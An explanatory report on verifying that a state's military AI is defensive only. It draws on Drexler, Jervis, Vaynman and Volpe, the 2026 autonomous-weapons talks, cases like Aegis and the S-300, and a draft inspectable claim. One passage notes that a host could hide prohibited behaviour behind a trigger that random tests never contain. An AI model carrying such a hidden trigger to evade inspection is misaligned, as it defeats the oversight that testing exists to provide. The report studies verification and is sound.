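# Verifying that a state's military AI systems are only defensive

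## The proposal and what makes it hard to verify

Verification in arms control means gathering and weighing evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement. Inspectors have counted missiles and warheads and taken samples at chemical plants. Some proposals for security between rival powers would have inspectors also examine artificial intelligence. Each side would keep its military AI but confine it to defence and let the other side confirm this.

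In a defensive-only claim, the host state, which opens its systems to examination, says that a named system can detect attacks, intercept them or harden targets against them, and can do nothing else of military use. Inspectors then examine the system on behalf of the other parties to check the claim.

Detecting an attack means noticing it and working out where it is heading, as when a model sorts radar echoes into birds, airliners and incoming missiles. Intercepting means stopping an attack in progress, by guiding a missile into another missile, jamming a drone or cutting an intruder off from a computer network. Hardening means making a target more difficult to damage before an attack, for example by finding and repairing flaws in the software that runs a power grid. The word "can" makes the claim demanding, because a government may sincerely intend to use a system only for defence and still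 own one that could be used for attack.

### Why rivals might want the claim checked

Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes the fullest case for such an arrangement in his essay *Coercive Cooperation*. He argues that advanced AI will let states design and build defensive forces on a very large scale, with weapons held to precise limits that rivals can check. A state protected in this way would not need to dominate anyone. Without this option, Drexler expects a race, because AI makes the military future so uncertain that no government can calculate how much strength is enough to deter an attack, and governments seeking deterrence will in practice pursue superiority.

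He sets out the choice as a payoff table. Each state either cooperates by seeking a stable defence or seeks domination through offensive superiority. Each cell lists State A's payoff first and State B's second.

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | +95, +95 | −100, +100 |
| A seeks domination | +100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

The figures are illustrative, and the question marks are Drexler's own: when both sides race, either could win everything or lose everything.

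On a strict reading, the table gives neither side a reason to cooperate. Against a cooperating rival, a state gets 95 by cooperating and 100 by seeking domination. Against a rival seeking domination, it is certain to lose 100 if it cooperates but has a chance of winning if it races. Seeking domination is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, yet if the race is an even gamble, both sides end up worse off than if they had cooperated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Drexler nevertheless expects informed and rational states to cooperate, provided they have "mutual confidence". Much of that confidence would have to come from verification.

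His figures allow a rough estimate of how reliable verification would need to be, though he does not make one. Suppose the race is an even gamble, worth 0 on average, and a state agrees to cooperate and then cheats. With probability *q*, its rival finds out in time to respond and both sides race; otherwise the cheater gets 100. Cheating is therefore worth 100 × (1 − *q*) on average, against 95 for honesty, so honesty is the better choice once *q* exceeds 0.05.

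That comforting result comes almost entirely from the five-point gap between 95 and 100. Drexler justifies the gap by arguing that if AI brings abundance to everyone, conquest adds little materially. He concedes in a note that this may undervalue the joy of crushing an adversary or reclaiming sacred soil. If a government valued victory at 200, the race would be worth 50 to it on average, cheating would be worth 200 − 150*q*, and its rival would need to detect more than 70% of violations. Both calculations also assume that a government will average national destruction, valued at −100, with the other outcomes. A government that will not accept any sizeable risk of destruction will need a higher detection rate than either calculation gives.

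Drexler himself thinks the obstacle is that states do not believe a cooperative outcome is possible. They race because they consider stable mutual defence technically implausible and refuse subordination, which leaves them no other option. His whole argument therefore depends on verified defence being feasible. To support this, he assumes superhuman AI that people can still steer and an enormous capacity to build what it designs. He also offers as a truism that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that states have less to fear from one another when they can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Drexler asserts that verification systems will be able to draw that distinction, but the essay does not show how they would do it for any particular weapon.

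He writes that the transition would benefit from how much offensive and defensive technologies have in common, because investments made during an arms race would become foundations for defence and defence contractors would find new work. The same overlap makes the inspectors' task harder, because it would also help a state that wanted to return to offensive systems. If a factory, a design team or a trained model converts easily from attack to defence, inspectors have to ask how easily it converts back.

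*Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) proposes verification through structured transparency, in which the parties control the flow of information so that each learns what it needs for an agreed purpose and little more. The tools include redaction, filters on which questions a party may ask, limits on how often it may ask them, and AI that searches data for an agreed pattern. An inspector might learn that an interceptor's range is below a treaty limit without learning the range. Drexler acknowledges difficulties with computational complexity, reliability and establishing trust in the arrangement. Establishing trust is the most important of these difficulties between military rivals, because whoever builds the filter could build it to mislead.

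### What there is to inspect

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that determine what it does. During training, a computer gives the model an example, such as a radar track that a person has already labelled, measures how far the model's answer is from the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a very large number of times. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights the way an engineer reads an ordinary program's code, line by line, and reliably predict what the model will do in every situation.

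A finished model is also easy to change. Fine-tuning, or further training, alters what an existing model does at a small fraction of the original cost. A developer with a model that recognises incoming missiles could fine-tune it on photographs of parked aircraft. A general-purpose model may need only a new written instruction.

To install a model, engineers copy its weights onto the computers of a radar station or a command post. They add ordinary software that feeds it sensor data and passes its output to an operator or directly to a machine. The system's capabilities therefore depend as much on these connections as on the model. For example, a model that predicts the path of a moving object may guide an interceptor towards a missile, but it could also guide a missile towards a ship if someone connected it to the right launcher.

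Inspectors therefore have to establish separately what the weights can do, what the surrounding software permits, which machines receive the output, and whether the files they examined are the ones in use. The last is a concern because the host state can replace a model by copying a file, without visibly changing the equipment.

### Checking from outside and checking with the host's help

States have long monitored each other's forces without permission, using satellites, intercepted signals and other intelligence. Arms-control treaties call the technical part of this monitoring "national technical means". The 1972 agreements limiting American and Soviet missiles relied on these means, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. Cooperative verification adds what only the inspected state can provide, such as entry to a site, records, or permission to install an instrument. The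 1987 American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave each country the right to send inspectors to the other's bases.

A state can still learn a good deal about a rival's military AI without the rival's cooperation. Satellites can count launchers and radars, follow the construction of data centres and watch exercises. But they cannot see a model's weights, and a launcher looks the same from orbit before and after a software update. Spies might steal a copy of the model, but a government that cited the copy as evidence would expose its source, and it would still have to show that the stolen version was the one in service. Verifying a defensive-only claim therefore depends on the host's cooperation much more than counting missile silos did, which gives the host some control over the evidence. Cooperation also covers only the systems that the host has declared and opened to inspection.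 For undeclared systems, rivals must still rely on satellites and intelligence.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

In March 2019 India destroyed one of its own satellites, which was enough to prove that it could. No similar test could prove that a state lacks this ability. If it fired at a satellite and missed, observers would reasonably suspect that it had missed on purpose.

A single demonstration can prove that a system can attack, because the claim is true if the system attacks in any set of circumstances. Proving that it cannot attack is harder, because that claim covers every set of circumstances, including those nobody has thought to try, and tests can only sample them. If inspectors put a system through 1,000 scenarios drawn at random and it never does anything prohibited, they can say with 95% confidence that it would misbehave in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 scenarios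 of the same kind. That result is useful if the system fails by accident, but much less useful if the host means to deceive, because the host can make the prohibited behaviour depend on a signal that no random scenario will contain.

The claim also covers what the inspected system could do after modest changes, such as a round of fine-tuning or a new cable. If the host has promised that *all* its military AI is defensive, the claim includes systems that the inspectors have never seen.

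Inspectors can prove that a system is incapable of something if they can show that it lacks what the task requires. A missile with fuel for 40 kilometres cannot strike a city 400 kilometres away, whatever software guides it. Such proof is much stronger than a long run of uneventful tests, because it does not depend on guessing what the host might try. It becomes harder to obtain the more a capability depends on software rather than fuel and hardware, because the missing piece may be a file that the host can add in an afternoon.

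The parties need to agree in advance who bears the burden of proof when doubt remains. Requiring inspectors to prove a violation lets a careful cheat pass, while requiring the host to prove absence can condemn a state that has nothing to find, as the case of Iraq shows. In late 2002 the UN Security Council required Iraq to account fully for its prohibited weapons programmes, and its declaration did not satisfy the inspectors or the United States. American-led forces invaded in March 2003, and the search that followed found no stockpiles of the kind the invading governments had described.

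More access would reduce the doubt, but access that proves compliance may also show an adversary how to attack. This is the transparency-security tradeoff. Inspectors of an air-defence system work for the states whose missiles it is meant to stop. If they learn which radar echoes the model dismisses as birds, their air force could design missiles that produce similar echoes. Giving them a copy of the model's weights would be worse, because the rival could rehearse attacks against the real defence in a laboratory as often as it liked. Researchers have studied this tradeoff in arms control generally, and Drexler allows for it, noting that uncertainty is sometimes stabilising and that structured transparency has a counterpart in "tailored opacity".

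However, the tradeoff weakens Drexler's argument that a state may be signalling hostile intent if it understands that mutual security is feasible and still rejects it. A state with a fragile defence and no plans to attack anyone also has a reason to keep inspectors out, and its rivals would have difficulty telling its refusal from a hostile state's.

### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no agreement in force provides for verifying what a state's military AI can do. The closest multilateral talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that covers particular kinds of weapon in separate protocols.

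Most of those parties want binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel oppose them and argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Washington proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument in a working paper quoted in Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026). Washington argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules faster, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it.

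On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the parties towards negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, while China abstained (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). But decisions under the convention require consensus, so one objection is enough to block them.

The parties' review meeting in Geneva ended early on 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The conference president said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). An expert group will meet for ten days a year, beginning in March 2027, and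 will recommend whether the text should be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

Even a binding protocol might leave the defensive-only question open, because these talks focus on who decides to fire. The expert group's working description, as summarised by 日本時事新聞, covers potentially lethal systems that identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. The description might well cover an automatic interceptor that could kill a pilot, but it would not cover a long-range missile that an officer aims at a chosen city and launches by hand.

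The United States and China have a looser understanding on the same subject. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen pointed out a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The understanding concerns how the two countries use their systems, so a state could honour it fully with AI built for attack.

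## Writing a "defensive only" claim that can be checked

Inspectors cannot test the statement "this system is defensive" until the parties agree what would make it false. Loose wording has undermined agreements before. Before the First World War, European governments banned poison gas only when it was released from projectiles, so German troops were technically within the rules when they opened canisters of chlorine at Ypres in 1915. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* takes this example from a survey of past agreements. It also cites a 1907 rule against bombing "undefended" cities, whose drafters did not foresee how little air defences would do to stop bombers.

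AI has no settled definition, so a state that promised to keep "its military AI" defensive could describe a targeting program as ordinary statistics and leave it out. A safer claim would name a particular computer and cover all the software on it.

### Five meanings of "defensive"

The word "defensive" can describe why a state owns a system, what the system could do, how its operators have set it up today, how they have used it, or how it fits with the rest of the state's forces. The same system can be defensive in one sense and offensive in another, and each sense requires different evidence.

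| What "defensive" describes | Evidence that would settle it | What inspectors could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's intention | The government's real plans, now and under later leaders | Doctrine, budgets and orders that the host chooses to show |
| What the system could do | Physical limits, and tests of the hardware and the model, including after modest changes | Firm measurements of hardware; test results for software, which leave more doubt |
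| Its present configuration | The files, settings and cables in service | Most of it on the day of a visit, little of it afterwards |
| Its record of use | A complete history of launches and targets | The host's logs, and whatever their own governments have observed |
| The posture of the whole force | The number, type and location of all the state's forces | Counts of declared and visible forces, but not undeclared software |

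Rivals care most about a state's intentions, which are the hardest thing for inspectors to establish. A French foreign minister told interwar disarmament negotiators that any weapon could be used for attack or defence, so the only way to judge it was to examine its owner's intentions. If he was right, inspectors can do little to verify a "defensive only" claim.

Negotiators have nevertheless written intention into a treaty. A 1995 protocol prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and sets no limit on a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre count this ban as a success and say one advantage is that its drafters did not have to predict how lasers would develop. But they also find that arms control works best for weapons of modest military value. A rule about design purpose is easier to maintain when few armies want the weapon, and almost every army wants air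 defence.

Inspectors can measure capability, and a claim about it remains true even if the government changes its mind. But a strict version of the claim rules out almost everything, since most military equipment could help an attacker somehow. Configuration is easier to inspect, but the finding is out of date once an engineer loads a new file. A record of use can prove that a state has attacked, but not that it will refrain from attacking in the future.

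A force's posture, meaning its size and where it is based, can make it defensive even when every weapon in it could attack. At the Washington naval conference of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Both sides kept battleships, but the terms were meant to ensure that neither fleet could cross the ocean and expect to win near the other's home waters. To check such an agreement, inspectors have to count ships and look at bases, because examining one ship closely tells them very little.

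### Jervis and his critics

The case for trying to distinguish defensive systems from offensive ones comes largely from Robert Jervis, on whom Drexler relies. Jervis's 1978 argument starts from the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer often make its neighbours less safe, even when nobody wants a war. He thought the dilemma's severity depended on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether the weapons that protect a state also allow it to attack.

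The security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage. Jervis thought it nearly disappeared if defensive weapons also differed from offensive ones, because a state could then protect itself without threatening anyone. Peaceful governments could recognise one another by the weapons they bought. They would also have warning of aggression, since an aggressor would first have to build offensive weapons, which usually takes time and is hard to disguise. A ban on the weapons most useful for attack would be an obvious treaty for them to sign.

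Software threatens the warning more than it threatens the other benefits. Jervis was thinking of tanks and bombers, which take years to produce in quantity. If a state can turn a defensive model into an offensive one in a week, its rivals have at most a week's notice, and only if they are monitoring the computer where the change is made.

Jervis also defined a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep the enemy out of one's territory but cannot enter the enemy's. Forts and fixed guns meet this test. Mobile short-range weapons are ambiguous because they can advance with an army.

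Critics had already attacked the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons in the 1930s. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat, remarked that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Jervis conceded much of this. German tanks broke through the Ardennes in 1940, but a well-placed French tank reserve could have cut off the breakthrough. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft missiles look defensive because they can only be used once enemy aircraft arrive.

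Sir John Simon, then British foreign secretary, replied that some weapons clearly fell on one side or the other even if no fine line could be drawn. Jervis asked whether a weapon helps more in attack or in defence. His discussion of tanks suggests a practical test, which is whether a state would still need the weapon if its rival had none. France would have had little need for tanks if Germany had none, but Germany needed them to break the French lines even if France had none. Drafters can apply a similar test to any system by asking whether its purpose depends on what the rival owns. A short-range interceptor has hardly any purpose if the rival has no aircraft, missiles or drones, while a long-range strike missile is useful whatever the rival has.

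A separate objection is that a good defense makes it safer for its owner to attack. Jervis compared such a defense to a bulletproof vest, which is as useful to a criminal as to a policeman. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not come to their aid and would adjust their policies. The forts could not be used to invade anyone, but they would free the German army to act in the east.

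Jervis answered that a state relying *mostly* on such defences could not menace others. His reply is sound, but it concerns the state's whole force, so it gives inspectors no reason to worry less about a fort or battery whose owner also has a large army.

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defend the wider offence-defence theory against critics who said the balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured. They define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender spends $1 billion and an attacker would need $3 billion to take the territory, the ratio is 3. If cheap interceptors mean the attacker would need $5 billion to overcome the same $1 billion defence, the ratio rises to 5 and defence has become easier.

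This measure does not require anyone to label a tank or a missile as offensive or defensive, so Madariaga's remark does not undermine it. But it gives inspectors little help in judging an individual system. Analysts have to estimate the ratio by working through a whole campaign, and even a high ratio does not show whether a particular state has bought forces for attack. A defensive-only claim about a named system still needs a test that works on single weapons, even though the theory does not.

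### Where military AI falls

*Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, examines how technology affects what states are willing to let others inspect. It replaces Jervis's distinction between offence and defence with one between military and civilian use, and scores technologies on two variables.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. It depends on how the two versions look, how much of their development process they share, where and how their owners deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which tends to increase as it becomes cheaper. When integration is high, giving inspectors more access to one system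 also reveals more about the many others that work the same way.

Vaynman and Volpe applied these variables to 24 weapon technologies, dividing some into periods, and compared the scores with the record of arms control.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with a mix of verification measures | Air defence: agreements that rely on intelligence or restrict inspections |
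| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: proposals but no agreement |

They call the bottom right cell a "dead zone", because there states need the most access and can least afford to give it.

A technology can move from one cell to another, as long-range rockets did. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and asked to inspect Soviet space-launch sites as well as missile bases, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for both. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and agreements limiting missiles followed. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly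 to the change in the rockets, and give better satellites less credit than other scholars do. The superpowers had other reasons for separating their rockets, but a state that wanted to make a credible claim could do something similar on purpose, by building its defensive system from parts and software that it uses nowhere else.

Air defence is easy to recognise as military and has many uses, so the main difficulty is what inspectors might learn. The Korean armistice and the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel dealt with this by letting inspectors count weapons only at designated ports or inside agreed zones, which does not require opening a control computer.

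Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and they call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". They argue that military AI will resemble civilian AI, with any signs of its purpose hidden in source code, and that governments will refuse to expose algorithms used in many of their forces and industries.

The evidence for that forecast is weaker than the word "forecast" suggests. Their rules exclude technologies that merely enable or improve other weapons, so AI is not among the 24, and the forecast extrapolates from other technologies. The dead zone contains five entries. They record no attempt at an agreement on motor vehicles, and states did ban biological weapons, though without a way to verify the ban. In the other three cases, cyber weapons, drones and space technology, governments considered limits but failed to agree on any. Space is the best documented, with three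 rounds of failed talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989.

Verifying a claim about a declared air-defence battery also requires less than verifying a treaty on military AI, because everyone agrees that the battery is military and inspectors need not search the civilian economy for disguised versions of it. They still have to distinguish attack from defence, which Vaynman and Volpe's variables do not measure. They also still face the problem of disclosure, because if the host runs the same model on its warships and fighter aircraft, inspectors who study it in a battery will learn about those systems too.

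Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when states cannot verify limits on capability, they should regulate behaviour instead, because others can observe its effects. They accept that a state can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for repeated, minor violations, but such rules are a poor safeguard against a surprise attack, which a defensive-only claim is supposed to rule out.

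### Three hard cases

In February 2008 the United States used a missile-defence interceptor to destroy a failed reconnaissance satellite of its own that was about to fall to Earth. The cruiser USS *Lake Erie* fired a single modified missile and hit the satellite about 247 km above the Pacific, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Succeeds in Intercepting Non-Functioning Satellite* (2008). The ship's Aegis system began as a defence against aircraft and anti-ship missiles, and the United States later adapted it to stop ballistic missiles as well. Officials chose Aegis largely because it had shot down ballistic missiles in 13 of 15 attempts, and US Missile Defense Agency staff modified it on a short schedule, according to the agency's *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense*. KeepTrack's *Today in Space History* (2026) describes how engineers adjusted the infrared seekers on three missiles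 to find a cooler target and updated the fire-control software.

The stated aim was to protect people from the satellite's hydrazine, a toxic fuel, of which it carried more than 1,000 pounds. Sceptics had reason to doubt this. The Federation of American Scientists noted that some 70 tons of space debris fall to Earth each year without hurting anyone and without any government mounting such an operation. Inspectors could not have settled this dispute over intent.

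Checking the configuration would not have helped either. If the inspectors had examined the ship a few months earlier, they would have found software and seekers set up to intercept ballistic missiles. A claim about present settings could have been true then and false by February, with no new ship, launcher or type of missile. The inspectors needed to know how high the interceptor could climb and how much work it would take to aim it at something in orbit. An interceptor too small to climb that high could not have hit a satellite, whatever its software.

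Russia's S-300, a long-range system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, could by contrast be used against ground targets without a hurried conversion. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian forces increasingly fired air-defence missiles at the ground because they were short of ground-attack missiles, according to a British Defence Ministry assessment in Ukrinform's *Russia increases use of air defence missiles for ground attacks*. The ministry judged that the missiles were likely to miss, and that their small warheads could threaten troops in the open and light buildings but would probably not penetrate hardened structures. On 30 September 2022 a missile hit a convoy near Zaporizhzhia, killing 25 civilians according to local authorities. British intelligence thought it was probably a long-range air-defence missile, the Kyiv Post reported.

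The capability was much older than the war. In May 2011 three Russian regiments fired five S-300 missiles at ground targets on a test range, and the Russian military said that all five hit, according to EMPR's *Russia's S-400 Arsenal*. Other countries have had similar weapons. The War Zone's *Russia Now Firing S-300 Surface-To-Air Missiles At Land Targets In Ukraine* mentions the Talos, a naval air-defence missile that could also attack targets on land or at sea with a nuclear warhead. Russia has accused Ukraine of firing Soviet-era S-200s at land targets, a claim examined in The War Zone's *Is Ukraine Using Old S-200 SAMs In The Land-Attack Role?*

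A claim that the S-300 was "designed to shoot down aircraft" would have been accurate, and a claim that it was ineffective against ground targets would have been defensible on military grounds, but neither would have ruled out the attack on the convoy at Zaporizhzhia. Drafters would have to explicitly exclude launches at ground targets. They would also have to keep track of missiles that leave service. *Russia Uses RM-48U Target Missiles in Ground Strikes Against Ukraine* describes reports that Russia has attacked with training targets made from old air-defence missiles, which an inventory of active interceptors would not include.

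A missile shield can be dangerous even if it only ever intercepts missiles, because a shield that does little against a full attack can protect a state that strikes first from retaliation. To use invented figures, suppose State B deters State A with 200 nuclear warheads, and A has 100 interceptors that each stop a warhead 80% of the time. If B launches everything, A's interceptors stop about 80 warheads and 120 get through, so the shield does not save A. But if A strikes first and destroys 170 of the warheads, it can fire three interceptors at each of the remaining 30. If interceptors fail independently, each warhead then has a 0.8% chance of getting through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and A has nearly four chances in five of stopping them all.

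Jervis observed that nuclear deterrence reverses the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive", because when each side's safety depends on being able to retaliate, defending one side's cities threatens the other side. Some arms controllers therefore opposed interceptors around cities but accepted them around missile silos, where they protect a state's ability to strike back.

Advocates of defence can fairly reply that in this example the first strike destroyed most of B's warheads. Without forces able to destroy 170 warheads on the ground, A gains little from its shield. But this means that the danger again depends on A's whole force. Inspectors could examine every interceptor, confirm that it can hit only warheads, and still miss the danger. To find it, they would need to compare the number and location of the interceptors with A's offensive forces and with what B could expect to have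 left after an attack.

### The example battery and its draft claim

An invented case illustrates what a workable claim would contain. A host state declares 50 identical air-defence batteries to a rival. Each battery has a radar, two cameras, a control computer, 24 interceptors and a link to the national command network. An AI model on the control computer sorts what the radar and cameras detect, predicts where each object is going and proposes which ones to shoot down. Ordinary software on the same computer turns a proposal into a launch command.

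The interceptors in this example have a reach of 15 km, meaning the greatest distance at which they can strike any target on any flight path. Reach needs a definition because, as EMPR points out, an air-defence missile's range against aircraft does not apply to ground strikes, where the flight path and guidance differ.

The host cannot truthfully say that these batteries have no military use except defense against air attack. A battery could fire at enemy troops who had landed 10 km away, and its radar could show a commander when the sky was clear for his own bombers. But the host can list the acts it rules out and word each claim so that a single finding could disprove it.

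| Draft sentence | Concerns | Finding that would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The launchers can fire only the declared interceptor, which cannot strike anything more than 15 km away. | Hardware | A launcher that accepts another missile, or an interceptor that reaches farther |
| Every battery stays at a declared site at least 20 km from any other state's territory. | Use | A battery anywhere else |
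| The model cannot pick out vehicles, ships or buildings as targets, even after fine-tuning up to an agreed cost. | Software | A test in which it does so |
| The control computer will not order a launch at anything on land or on the water, whatever the model proposes. | Software | One such order |
| No battery sends target data to any other weapon, directly or through the command network. | Hardware and software | A connection or message that carries such data |
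| All 50 batteries run the software that inspectors examined, and the host gives 30 days' notice of any change. | Software and use | One battery with different files, or a change without notice |

The draft omits the words "AI" and "defensive" and any statement about the host's intentions. It also does not require a person to approve each launch, because that rule would not change what the battery can hit.

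Limits on reach and location together give more assurance than any of the claim's statements about software. An interceptor that can strike no farther than 15 km cannot hit a rival's territory from a site 20 km away, even if its model is excellent at finding tanks and the host has lied about everything else on the computer. These limits add specific distances to Jervis's definition of a defensive weapon.

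The protection lasts only while the batteries stay where they are. To cover an invasion, as Egypt did in 1973, a host would first have to move them towards the border, and rivals might see the movement by satellite. The sentences about software deal with dangers that the batteries' range and location do not limit, above all a battery that finds targets for longer-range weapons elsewhere.

The sentence about the model is the hardest of the six to satisfy. A general-purpose model, trained on all kinds of images, would probably fail it, so the host would need a narrow model that has learned to recognise only objects in flight. Even then, the result would depend on how much fine-tuning the parties allow for, because with enough of it a developer could retrain almost any vision model to find trucks.

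The draft's six sentences, with their distances, costs and deadlines, make a complicated rule. Lamberth and Scharre find that in wartime, simple and complete bans have generally held better than rules with exceptions. They add that the United States and the Soviet Union managed very detailed agreements, partly because only two parties had to agree and the rules governed building weapons in peacetime. The draft would need similar conditions. It would also need a companion agreement on total forces, because nothing in it would stop the host from using the 1,200 interceptors to guard the airfields it meant to attack from.

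Engineers can advise on the numbers in the draft but cannot settle them. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each government had made a political judgment about how much doubt it could accept. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the category that needed the inspections. The limit on fine-tuning is the part of this draft most likely to be left out in the same way, because checking it would require the host to let a rival's experts try to turn its model into a weapon.

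## Checking physical limits on sensors, launchers and interceptors

Inspectors can check part of the draft claim by measuring the hardware, without looking at the model. Lamberth and Scharre recommend this approach for AI weapons because a host can update the software after the inspectors leave. They suggest that governments worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, since inspectors would struggle to tell the autonomous ones from the rest. Cold War negotiators similarly limited whole classes of missile because counting missiles was easier than finding out which ones had nuclear warheads.

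### What inspectors can measure

The longer a physical limit would take to remove, the more useful it is. The removal times below are rough and assume the host has no hidden replacement parts.

| Feature | How inspectors can measure it | What a change would take |
|---|---|---|
| Range and fuel | Weigh a sample, test its motor, track its flights | A new motor or missile, usually years |
| Warhead | Neutron detectors for nuclear warheads; opening a sample for others | Hours or days if another warhead fits |
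| Seeker, the sensor in the missile's nose | Take a sample apart and test what it responds to | Weeks for an adjustment, longer for a new design |
| Launcher fit | Measure the tubes, mounts and connectors | Days to months, depending on what else the launcher was built to fire |
| Site | Satellite photographs and visits | Years for a large building, minutes for a truck |
| Direction of a radar's view | Photographs of the antenna | Years if the antenna is part of a building, seconds if it turns |

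Range seems the simplest of these to check, but the parties have to agree on how to define it. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, defined range in two ways. A cruise missile flies like an aircraft, so its range was the farthest it could go before running out of fuel. For a new type of ballistic missile, which coasts most of the way after its motor burns out, range was the longest distance flown in any test.

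The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that both definitions caused problems. Russia flew its RS-26 ballistic missile about 5,800 km in May 2012 and about 2,050 km in each of two later tests. The single long flight put the missile outside the ban, even if Russia intended it for nearer targets. Observers could rarely work out a cruise missile's maximum range from one flight. They also had to know whether it was launched from the ground, because the treaty allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. The United States saw Russia begin testing a new cruise missile in 2008 but did not publicly accuse Russia of a violation until 2014, partly because it took years to establish that the missile was ground-launched.

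The treaty exempted interceptors of any range if the owner had "developed and tested" them solely against objects not on the earth's surface. A single test against a ground target would visibly break such a rule. But a clean test record proves little about what an interceptor can hit. In 2008 the United States hit one of its own satellites with a type of interceptor it had never fired at a satellite before.

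### Identifying a missile in a sealed canister

The best-known physical measurement in arms control comes from the same treaty. The Soviet Union planned to convert some bases for the SS-20, which the treaty banned, to house the SS-25, whose range of 10,500 km put it outside the treaty. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister on a mobile launcher, and American negotiators worried that a canister might conceal an SS-20. Neutron measurements could distinguish the two, because nuclear warheads give off neutrons and the SS-20 had three warheads while the SS-25 had one.

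The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one base of each type and measured the neutrons coming through the missile canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark. At later inspections the team measured each canister from outside. If the reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile passed; otherwise the hosts had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings.

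The random opening guarded against the removal of two warheads from an SS-20, a trick the detector might have missed. If one of a base's nine canisters hid a banned missile, a single random opening would have a one-in-nine chance of finding it. Ten inspections would have about a 69% chance, provided the host could not move the missile between inspections.

The host gave up little secrecy under this arrangement, because the Americans learned hardly anything beyond the number of warheads, which they already knew. Both sides recorded the same data and accepted the same physics. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that AI has no equivalent measurement that experts everywhere would accept. That is true of a model, but an interceptor controlled by AI still has a weight, a motor and a warhead that inspectors can measure.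 The neutron test could distinguish between two known missiles, but it would have been much less useful for a design the inspectors had never measured.

Under New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, American inspectors later used neutron detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were not nuclear. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) reports the first use of a new model in Russia. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) notes that the INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 and New START expired in February 2026. Inspectors therefore no longer have the right under either treaty to use these instruments, although the instruments still work.

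### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty confined defences against long-range missiles to a few places because the United States and the Soviet Union feared that a nationwide shield would undermine their ability to retaliate. Both still wanted to keep air defences and early-warning radars. The treaty therefore had to separate permitted defensive systems from prohibited ones that used similar equipment, and each side had to check the other's compliance using satellites and other national technical means.

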